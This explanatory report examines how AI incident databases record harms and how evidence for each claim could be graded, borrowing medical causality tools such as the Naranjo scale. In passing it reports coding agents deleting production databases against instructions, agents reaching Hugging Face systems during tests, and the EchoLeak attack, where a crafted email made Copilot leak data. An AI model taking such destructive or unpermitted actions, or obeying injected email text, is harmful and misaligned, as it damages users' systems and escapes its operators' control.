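# Grading the Strength of Evidence Behind Entries in AI Incident Databases

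## AI incident databases and what their entries contain

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm, contributed to it or came close to doing so. Editors or software gather news articles, court filings, company statements and personal accounts, and write a short record of each event. Researchers, policymakers and journalists sort and count the records to see which harms are common or growing. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly through systematic incident reporting, but AI has nothing comparable. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that few laws require anyone to report AI incidents, and those laws are narrow, so the public collections depend on what people choose to publish. A record may be based on a judge's order or one person's blog post,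 and nobody checks every claim before it is added.

Incident 1424 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the main collections, rests partly on a 2026 newsletter post on the publishing site Substack, in which the writer described losing a working database. The post, now AIID's *Report 7027* (2026), has a headline that begins "How I Dropped Our Production Database". The incident record has two sources in all, and its title states that a "Claude Code Agent Reportedly Deleted" the infrastructure, database and snapshots of DataTalks.Club through Terraform. (Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, and Terraform is a tool that builds and removes cloud servers from written instructions.) The writer's headline describes the deletion as the writer's own act, but an editor chose to name the software in the incident title. Both descriptions can be fair, since an agent of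 this kind acts with permissions that a person gave it.

A report is a source document, such as the Substack post. An entry is the record that an editor or a program writes from one or more reports, sometimes dozens. The AI Incident Database (AIID) calls an entry an "incident ID". Its *Enterprise AI systems* page lists 34 reports under a single incident about Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly showed gender bias when it ranked candidates.

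### From report to entry in the AIID

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet and is maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. In 2024 it held a little over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). It has since doubled in size. On 14 May 2026 McGregor put the number of reports at 6,173 (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, 2026), and by the end of July the incident IDs had reached 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The true number of incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire an ID when they merge duplicates.

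Anyone may submit a report, and human editors review it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; second version, 1 October 2026) contains their rules. The submitter provides the source's web address, author, publication date and full text, and indicates whether it documents an incident or an issue. The guide defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected, such as a weakness that researchers have demonstrated but no attacker has used.

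The editor next searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new report to it, whether the report is a second news article or covers a later lawsuit or regulator's inquiry. If there is none, the editor picks the source that best establishes the event (the guide ranks official documents first) and writes an entry with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. To qualify as an incident, the event has to pass a test of five questions.

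1. *Is there a specific event?* A trend or a general criticism of a product does not qualify.
2. *Is an AI system identifiable?* The exact model may remain unknown, but the source has to establish that some AI capability was at work.
3. *Is the system causally implicated?* If a company's AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary access controls, the event falls outside, because no AI component caused the leak. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.
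4. *Is there harm or credible near harm?* A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power has produced a near harm. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually has not.
5. *Is the evidence good enough?* The editor needs a source that bears out the core of what happened, and has to be able to state what remains uncertain without resorting to guesswork.

Only the fifth question concerns the quality of the evidence, and a single source can satisfy it. Atherton and McGregor's governing principle is that the database records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". They call a system "implicated" if it played an important part in the events, whether or not it had a defect or its developer broke any law. Editors signal doubt with words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly", and they are supposed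 to revise an entry or remove it from the incident collection when later reporting undermines its core.

Editors also decide where one event ends and another begins. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. An editor could record the same facts as one entry for the whole affair or as one entry for each family, a difference of thousands of entries.

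### The OECD's automated monitor

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a much larger collection with almost no human editing. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

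The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor (AIM) turns news into entries. Event Registry, a news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, screens the event summaries and discards events that seem unrelated, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way from its text, and the event takes the majority label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, harm type, severity and other details from three articles, which the pipeline selects by their outlets' rank in their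 own countries. Finally, the software finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any describes the same event. The software creates a new entry if none does.

The OECD's pipeline runs daily and adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage, and it warns that articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event. The pipeline also generates the summary when it creates the entry. An error in the first account can therefore remain there, while a correction, or a court ruling a year later, appears as a separate entry or not at all. The AIID's editors would add both the correction and the ruling to the original entry.

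The published method for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reads the same in December 2026 as it did in September 2025, but the software has evidently changed. Its machine-written explanations now also include "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use" among the possible labels, and the method page mentions neither. That page also gives two figures for daily output, around 10 incidents and hazards and an average of 30. The list grew from about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, or some 33 a day, which supports the higher figure.

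Entries from before November 2024 came from older machine-learning techniques. The OECD's *Event Registry data* page describes one component, which scored the sentiment of an article's first five sentences. The OECD is re-annotating these older entries with the current method. Until it finishes, differences between entries from before and after that date will partly reflect the change in method.

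The automated sorting makes visible mistakes. On 4 December 2026, AIM added two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which was set off by investors' fears about AI and cryptography. An entry from September combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with a separate copyright lawsuit against the company. The labels are also inconsistent. AIM recorded a hazard when police in Argentina stopped a teenager who had used ChatGPT to plan a school attack, because the harm never happened. But it recorded an incident when bank staff in Taiwan stopped an elderly man from paying a scammer who had sent him AI-generated images, although that harm was also prevented. Many hazards are only warnings, such as the speeches by the head of MI6 and by an investor in Anthropic that were listed in early December. The OECD states that it "does not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or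 validity" of the third-party information in AIM.

### AIAAIC and the MIT AI Incident Tracker

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent project that curates its entries by hand, with volunteers and submissions from the public. Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it can include controversies about algorithms. The best guide to its size is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged the three databases as they stood in early September 2026, grouped duplicates, and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, so AIAAIC must hold more than a thousand that the AIID lacks. AIM supplied the other 6,129, from a list of roughly 17,000 at the time. Most of the AIM entries left out were hazards, duplicates, or events in which AI had not contributed to a harm.

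The fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AIID's reports and uses a language model to label each one by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026 and that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the labels. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified ten incidents, and the team compared eight models with the reviewers' agreed answers. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was moderate or worse on the ordered scales, and on severity it was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. After the team rewrote some of the instructions, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement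 on all five classification schemes.

The reviewers were told to rely only on the text of the reports and ignore anything else they knew. This makes the comparison with the model fair, but it limits what the result can show, because a model could score perfectly on a report that is entirely false.

| Collection | How entries come about | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors work from reports that anyone may submit | Entry numbers up to 1618 | End of July 2026 |
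| AIM | Language models sort clustered news | About 19,660 incidents and hazards | Early December 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Curators and volunteers work by hand | 2,872 incidents jointly with the AIID, without duplicates | September 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model re-labels AIID incidents | 1,600 incidents | November 2026 |

### Why the entries are not a census

A harm enters these databases only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI and records it, and most harms probably fail at one of these steps. AIID Incident 1575 concerns hiring tools that allegedly scored job applicants in secret, and an applicant who doesn't know she was scored can't report losing a job because of it. The victim of a telephone scam who hears a relative's voice may never find out whether software produced it. Even when people recognize a harm as AI-related, someone still has to save the conversation,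 keep the sensor log or file a complaint. Paeth and colleagues note that even a small error rate in a chatbot with millions of users can affect thousands of people, and few of them will record it.

Many AI incidents probably never reach the databases because no one discloses them. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts AI with aviation, where US law requires the industry to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities have no mandate to share the reports with the public. California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and it does not require publication either. Companies seldom report incidents voluntarily. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues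 could match to companies' securities filings, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

Whether a database captures a published harm depends partly on language, prominence and the editors' time. Of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026, about fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that he searched the local press and worked backwards after seeing reports of manipulated media around an election there. He warns against reading the cluster as a measure of how often such harms occur. Presumably many other countries would yield a similar cluster if somebody looked.

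The last filter is scope, which differs between databases. On 19 July 2026, ChatGPT stopped working for users in several countries. The OECD gave the event an entry, *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026), based on about 250 complaints and the disruption to "critical digital workflows". The AIID's guide excludes outages, regardless of the number of complaints, unless they have a documented and serious consequence, such as interrupted emergency care.

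These filters remove some kinds of harm more than others. Mengesha and colleagues find that news-based collections over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse ones. Atherton, who edits the AIID, told TIME that all the reporting so far is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's own analysts sort AIM's contents into 14 themes and are careful to track each theme's share of media coverage, which the data can measure.

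A rising count is also hard to interpret because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the number of entries depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. If the entries on robotaxis double in a year, the cars may have become more dangerous, there may be twice as many of them, or reporters may have taken more interest. Entries also don't correspond one-to-one with harms. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among US users, they found two full matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries represented two people, while the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a few of them summarised statements about whole populations of users and three others reported safety tests.

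Entries also differ in how strong their evidence is, and the counts don't reflect this. One OECD entry concerns job losses that an anonymous source blamed on an AI system. The event is classified as an incident, even though the entry's machine-written explanation includes the caveat that "the information is unverified and anonymous". In the AIID's summer batch, Incident 1577 concerns a lawyer's filing against Frontier Airlines, in which a court identified citation errors by ChatGPT and sanctioned the lawyer. Incident 1528 is an allegation that an AI-enabled surgical navigation system contributed to a patient's stroke. Each counts as one of the 148 new entries. A ranking by severity would place the stroke far above the false citations, although the evidence for it is much weaker.

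## What an evidence grade measures

An evidence grade rates how well the available evidence supports a claim, and an entry makes several claims at once. The evidence behind the stroke entry is weak, but perhaps not for every claim. Hospital records could show beyond doubt that the patient had a stroke and that the surgeon used the navigation system, even if nobody could show that using the system led to the stroke. A single grade for the whole entry would hide this difference.

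The first four questions of the AIID's inclusion test already separate these claims, but an editor answers the fifth question, about the quality of the evidence, only once for the whole entry. Grading an entry properly means answering the fifth question separately for each of the first four.

### The four claims

An entry makes four claims, and the strength of the evidence varies among them: an event happened, an AI system was involved, harm of a stated extent resulted, and the AI system contributed to that harm. The title of AIID Incident 101, "Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm", makes all four claims about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

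1. *The event happened.* The support for the wrongful accusations is about as strong as it gets, since the affair led the government to resign, as Paeth and colleagues note.
2. *An AI system was involved.* Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, report that journalists discovered in 2018 that the tax authority had been using a risk prediction system to detect benefit fraud. The evidence that it used one is good, but because the starting date is unknown, some early accusations may have had nothing to do with the system.
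3. *Harm of a stated extent resulted.* Thousands of households fell into debt, and an outsider can verify a debt. Hoffmann and Frase call such harm tangible. The families' distress is intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly, so a claim about its extent is harder to support.
4. *The AI system contributed to that harm.* The title has "due to", whereas Paeth and colleagues write "in part due to". To know whether a given family would have escaped accusation without the algorithm, one would have to know what officials would have done instead. Paeth and colleagues accept that some questions of this kind have no attainable answer.

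The fourth claim, that the system contributed to the harm, can be true only if the other three are, so it can't be better supported than the weakest of them. Suppose that an event is 99% likely to have happened, that an AI system is 95% likely to have been involved if it did, that harm of the stated extent is 90% likely given both, and that the system's contribution is 50% likely given all three. The chance that the whole entry is true is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 42%. Averaging the four figures gives about 84%, which would make a doubtful entry look well supported.

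Grading only the fourth claim would avoid that mistake, but readers couldn't tell from a low grade what was missing. A sensor log might show whether the system was switched on, and a medical record might show how badly someone was hurt, but neither can replace the other. Different readers also need different claims. An engineer who wants to know what an agent can do can use an entry in which the harm is doubtful, while an insurer probably can't.

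Grading each claim separately also guards against what Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, calls source laundering. An AI-generated answer may display a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the publisher supports, and readers mistake the name's placement for verification. Incident databases have a milder form of this problem because they attach reports to an entry rather than to the claims within it. A reader who sees 34 reports under an incident can't tell how many of them address its cause.

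### Severity and other things a grade is not

An evidence grade can be high even when the harm is minor, as one AIID entry shows. It concerns an emergency motion with AI-generated legal errors that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. The motion is a court document, so anyone can check its contents against the law. Atherton and McGregor use the entry's title, which has no "allegedly" or "reportedly", as a model for editors. Errors like these would waste the court's and the parties' time but injure nobody.

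The other entry, Incident 711, concerns the US road-safety regulator's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after more than a dozen fatal crashes. There is little doubt about the deaths, but Paeth and colleagues cite the entry as an example of reporting that groups crashes together without the technical details that would tell them apart. Readers can't tell from such reports whether Autopilot caused a particular crash, failed to prevent it or made no difference.

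Severity is how bad the reported harm is, assuming the report is true. The deaths are far more severe than the errors in the motion. If the investigation cleared Autopilot completely, the deaths would be just as severe, and only the grade of the fourth claim would change.

Severity ratings and evidence grades are easiest to confuse at the bottom of a severity scale. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the lowest of the five severity levels is "Negligible", which includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A reader can't tell from this rating whether somebody looked for an injury and found none, or whether the reports didn't mention one. An evidence grade has to distinguish these cases. In the second case, the claim of harm is unassessable, meaning there is too little information to grade it.

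Confidence in a classification is also separate from the strength of the evidence. Two people can quickly agree that Incident 711 belongs under physical harm while the cause of the crashes remains uncertain. People can also disagree about a classification when they have the same evidence. The two experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot read identical reports but agreed only weakly on severity. The team suspects this was because the reports were incomplete, the experts had different experience, and the categories require judgment. Better evidence would have removed only the first problem.

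An incomplete record can still contain enough evidence to prove its claim. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools that an agent used. These gaps matter in Incident 711, where a vehicle's log might establish what caused a crash. They matter much less for the motion, because readers can see its errors without knowing which program wrote them. An entry with every field filled in may still depend entirely on one person's account.

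Good evidence of how often a harm occurs in a population may reveal little about any one case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI is well placed to count these users, but the count doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to anyone's condition. Gomez and colleagues tried to apply the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI, and found the question unanswerable for a single interaction. Mengesha and colleagues' four-tier evidence scale also concerns populations, since it rates estimates of total harm and exposure.

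Legal liability depends on the law as well as the facts. A company may owe nothing to a person its system demonstrably harmed, or may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell editors to keep describing wrongdoing as alleged after a settlement without an admission. They also warn researchers that an incident title is not a finding of liability or technical causation.

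### What the existing labels measure

According to Atherton and McGregor, AIID editors use "allegedly", "reportedly" and "purportedly" largely based on whether anyone has admitted the facts or formally ruled on them. Editors use these words for a source's allegations and for pending lawsuits. They state an event directly once the company admits it, and a violation once a court or regulator formally finds one. If someone disputes that a video is AI-generated, the editor attributes the judgment, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". While a lawsuit is pending, an accusation is "alleged" whether it is supported by hours of video or by nothing.

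A single adverb also can't show which claim it qualifies. In "Claude Code Agent Reportedly Deleted", "reportedly" could apply to the deletion or to the agent's part in it. Incident 101 has no such word, although its causal claim is much weaker than its claim that the accusations happened. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check separately whether a source establishes AI involvement and whether it establishes harm, but the entry has only an optional note, not a field, for recording the answers.

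The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), an optional set of labels for AIID incidents, has two levels of certainty. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) ask annotators to identify what a system was for, how it worked and which technical fault led to the harm. Annotators mark a label "known" if it is almost certainly relevant to the incident, and "potential" if the certainty is only above average. In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% were potential.

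To assign these labels, annotators start with the system's goal, such as translation, which the reports usually reveal. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal, note which methods those systems used, and combine this with expert knowledge to infer the likely method. They then add the method to the search and infer the likely fault in the same way. A "potential" fault may therefore reflect what usually goes wrong in similar systems, without any direct evidence about this one. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, and annotators can upgrade a label when more information arrives. But the procedure assumes that the event happened, and the modifiers don't cover the extent of the harm. The taxonomy also fits poorly when the technology worked as intended, as with a malicious deepfake.

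The automated tool that classified incidents for the MIT tracker also produced its confidence ratings. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tool assessed whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable classification. A long first-person story gives a classifier far more information than a regulator's one-line notice, though the notice may be much better evidence. An older description of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* confusingly called the rating "information quality/confidence in analysis". In its current description of the incident view, MIT mentions no such rating and warns instead that the quality and reliability of the reports vary.

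Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. This rate measures errors in reading and scoring, not how many of the reported harms occurred. It dates from April 2025 and may no longer hold, because the *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025) lists harm severity among its changes, and the scale has since grown from ten categories of harm to thirteen.

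In the 2025 procedure, the tool rated severity in a separate step, from a structured list of the reported harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. Removing the commentary probably made the ratings more consistent, but it may also have removed evidence about whether the harm was real, such as a journalist's doubts. The June update added fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations, which help readers find the cases that need further review.

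*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) attaches a confidence level to each of its 487 records about AI agents. Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or vulnerability. The registry prefers the originating source, such as a vendor, researcher, court or regulator. If that source is unavailable, a secondary report can support a record at medium confidence. Of the 487 records, 457 have high confidence and 30 have medium. Another 52 leads without a retrievable source are quarantined and left out of the statistics.

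Kumar and colleagues say that the quotation proves only that a source made the claim, and that they have not reproduced the events. A vendor's statement about its own product can be rated high confidence, while a careful newspaper summary of a document that has since gone offline can be rated only medium. The label is also of little use for telling records apart, since 94% of them are at the top level.

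The registry's other fields are more useful for telling the four claims apart. One field separates harm to a real party from a capability that was only demonstrated. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and Kumar and colleagues code this as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The paper on this attack, known as EchoLeak, called it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues code it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. The first two claims have good support in the EchoLeak record, and the third has none. Kumar and colleagues also flag 113 records in which the agent's causal role is debatable. They enter "unknown" where the sources lack the information, as in 390 records on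 whether a safeguard held.

Raftari compares three sets of security incidents from 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real systems during tests, and assigns each material claim about them one of three evidence levels. Level A is primary evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable secondary reporting that clearly attributes the claim. Level C covers unverified synthesis, inference and wording found only in an AI-generated answer.

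This scheme correctly attaches its ratings to claims, but it bases them on the type of source. In its accounts of how its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that the agents ran code on 41 production workers and gave an assurance that its own customer data was unaffected. Both statements qualify as Level A, though the company had far more reason to give the assurance than to make the admission. Level A evidence can also turn out to be wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and disclosed three incidents in July. In September it disclosed a fourth, which was found only when someone examined sessions that the first review had omitted.

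### Schemes that separate the claims

No published scheme found so far rates the strength of the evidence for each of the four claims. The closest is the AI harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which applied it to nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work.

Hoffmann and Frase define AI harm by four elements: an entity, a harm that it experienced or could have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The link requires a clear chain of events, and it requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classified each incident independently. Their questions included whether tangible harm occurred, whether the incident involved an AI system, and whether the technology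 can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome (the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* has the full list). They could answer the last two with yes, no or maybe.

Annotators use "maybe" for several situations, so it isn't always a middling evidence grade. On AI involvement, they choose it when they can't decide whether a program counts as AI or ordinary automation. That can be a problem of definition, which more evidence about the event wouldn't solve. On the causal link, it means the link is unclear, either because the reports contradict each other or because they don't discuss it. A "yes" is also ambiguous, because it can rest on a court's finding or on a confident accusation in a blog post. The discrimination field is stricter. Annotators may record discrimination only on clear evidence and must mark conflicting accounts as unsure. No question covers whether the reported event happened.

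Other researchers assess one claim separately. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, flags cases where reports can't confirm that the harm fully materialized, and it avoids causal claims. Gomez and colleagues focus on the causal claim. They propose eight criteria for deciding which incidents call for an international response. The first is whether AI was a causal factor, and it has its own confidence levels. They discard incidents that fail this criterion before assessing severity.

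## How medicine grades single cases and bodies of research

Doctors and drug regulators have graded incomplete accounts of harm for decades. They separately assess whether a drug harmed a particular patient and how certain a general conclusion is, given a body of research, such as that the drug causes liver damage. Answering one question may not answer the other. A large trial can show that an antibiotic causes rashes in 2% of patients, but a doctor can't tell from that result what caused a particular patient's rash. If she establishes that the antibiotic caused it, she still won't know how often that happens.

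The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden analyses reports of suspected side effects from many countries. UMC uses one method for single reports and another for several reports of the same side effect, according to its *Clinical assessment*. Researchers who review studies mostly use a third method, GRADE.

### One patient and one drug

The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, is used to assess single reports of suspected drug reactions. Proof that a drug caused a reaction is rare, because few reactions are specific to one drug and there is usually no diagnostic test. National drug-safety centres helped develop the system for this situation. An assessor reads the report and chooses one of six categories.

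| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, and no known disease or other drug can explain the event. The response to stopping the drug is plausible. The event is a specific, recognised reaction. If necessary, the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, and disease or other drugs are an unlikely explanation. The response to stopping the drug is clinically reasonable. |
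| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing or unclear. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable, and disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation. |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or somebody is already examining additional data. |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it. |

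Several criteria depend on dechallenge, which means stopping the suspected drug to see whether the reaction ends. Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Each is a small experiment that compares the same patient on and off the drug. Dechallenge can mislead because many complaints go away by themselves. A reaction that returns with the drug is less likely to be a coincidence, but doctors can rarely justify exposing a patient to the same danger twice.

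Small differences in wording separate the upper categories. "Plausible" timing requires a positive argument that the drug was responsible, while "reasonable" timing is anything that isn't unreasonable. A "certain" case also requires an event that is specific in itself, such as an immediate severe allergic reaction to a drug that the patient has taken before. An ordinary headache could never qualify, even if it came back on rechallenge. WHO-UMC recommends starting with "possible" or "probable", which are by far the most common categories, and moving up or down one step at a time until the criteria fit. Previous knowledge about the drug plays a relatively small part, because the system is meant to help find unknown reactions.

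The categories at the bottom of the table are just as useful because they separate evidence against a causal link from missing evidence. "Unlikely" requires evidence against the drug being the cause. If evidence is missing, the assessor chooses "conditional" when more may arrive and "unassessable" when it won't.

### A case on the Naranjo scale

The Naranjo scale (1981) replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. The assessor answers yes, no or unknown to each and adds up the points. A total of 9 or more means the drug is rated a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

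Suppose a man starts an antibiotic for a chest infection on Monday, and on Wednesday a rash spreads over his back. His doctor examines the rash and stops the drug, and the rash fades within four days. Doctors have firmly established that this antibiotic can cause rashes, but some viruses cause them too, and the man may have one of those viruses.

| Question | Yes | No | This case |
|---|---|---|---|
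| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | Yes: −1 |
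| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | Not measured: 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |

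The total is 4, so the antibiotic is a possible cause. If a test rules out a virus and the doctor can think of no other cause, the score for question 5 changes from −1 to +2. The total rises to 7 and the antibiotic becomes a probable cause. If the man later takes the same antibiotic by mistake and the rash returns, the total reaches 9 and the antibiotic becomes a definite cause.

The scale's weakness is that it scores every "unknown" answer as 0. A report that names a drug and a rash but leaves all ten answers unknown totals 0, which the scale classes as "doubtful". A report in which a doctor confirmed the rash (+1) but the rash began before the first dose (−1) also totals 0. The first report contains no evidence about the cause, while the second nearly rules out the drug. The WHO-UMC system would class the first as "unassessable" and the second as "unlikely".

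Most routine reports leave a lot unknown. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) had a junior assessor and a senior expert apply the Naranjo scale to 1,562 drug-reaction pairs from 215 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They rated 867 pairs doubtful, 685 possible, 10 probable and none definite. A single report supplied 371 of the pairs, so these proportions may not be typical, but every pair scored 0 on rechallenge and on questions 6 to 9.

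Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, found much the same in 723 reports from the same FDA database. Their human assessors gave 0 for timing in 99% of cases, because the reports didn't say when treatment began or ended. Of the nine questions the team analysed, only those on alternative causes and objective evidence had answers that varied enough to tell cases apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the same reports, often awarded the two points for timing anyway, inferring from context that the drug had come first. Those inferences may often have been right, but the human assessors had deliberately avoided making them.

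### Appraising the report itself

A high score on the Naranjo scale means little if the patient never took the drug. In 2018, Murad and colleagues published a tool for appraising case reports that covers the more basic question of whether the patient took it. *Dengue and Acute Pancreatitis*, a systematic review that uses the tool, lists the tool's eight questions under four headings.

- *Selection.* Do the reported patients represent everything the doctor or hospital saw, or might there have been similar patients whom nobody reported?
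- *Ascertainment.* Did the authors adequately establish the exposure, such as taking a drug? Did they adequately establish the outcome?
- *Causality.* Did they rule out other causes? Was there a rechallenge? Did the effect vary with the dose? Did they follow the patient for long enough?
- *Reporting.* Is there enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work, or for doctors to apply it to their own patients?

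The dengue reviewers left out the questions on rechallenge and dose, because Murad and colleagues designed them for drugs, and scored each report out of six. *Lung histopathological findings in COVID-19 disease* treats the question on other causes as mainly about drugs too, and judges the quality of each report overall. That reading of the question seems too narrow, since a patient with COVID-19 can have damaged lungs for other reasons.

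Like a single grade for a whole incident entry, a total out of six hides which part of the evidence is missing.

### How far assessors agree

No single method for assessing whether a drug caused a reaction is generally accepted. A 2008 systematic review found 34, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017). Some relied on expert judgement, others on fixed questions or formal probabilities. In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reaction*, Pradhan, Lavallée and colleagues (2023) compared 21 tools and considered the Naranjo scale the best combination of coverage and ease of use. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), four judges applied ten sets of rules to the same 44 cases, and the results varied with the rules.

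Researchers usually test these methods by giving the same cases to several people and calculating kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The developers of the Naranjo scale reported that kappa between pairs of raters rose from 0.21–0.37 with overall judgement to 0.69–0.86 with the scale. But those raters worked from published case reports, which tend to be unusually complete. Mouton and colleagues report that two later studies found about the same agreement with the scale as with overall judgement.

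In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (2011), Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues had seven raters apply the Naranjo scale to 40 cases and obtained a kappa of 0.45. They then turned the scale's questions into a flowchart, the Liverpool tool. On the same 40 cases, the share of "definite" verdicts rose from 3% with the Naranjo scale to 45% with the Liverpool tool, which shows how much the design of a form can affect the verdict. In further testing, they reported a kappa of 0.60 for the new tool.

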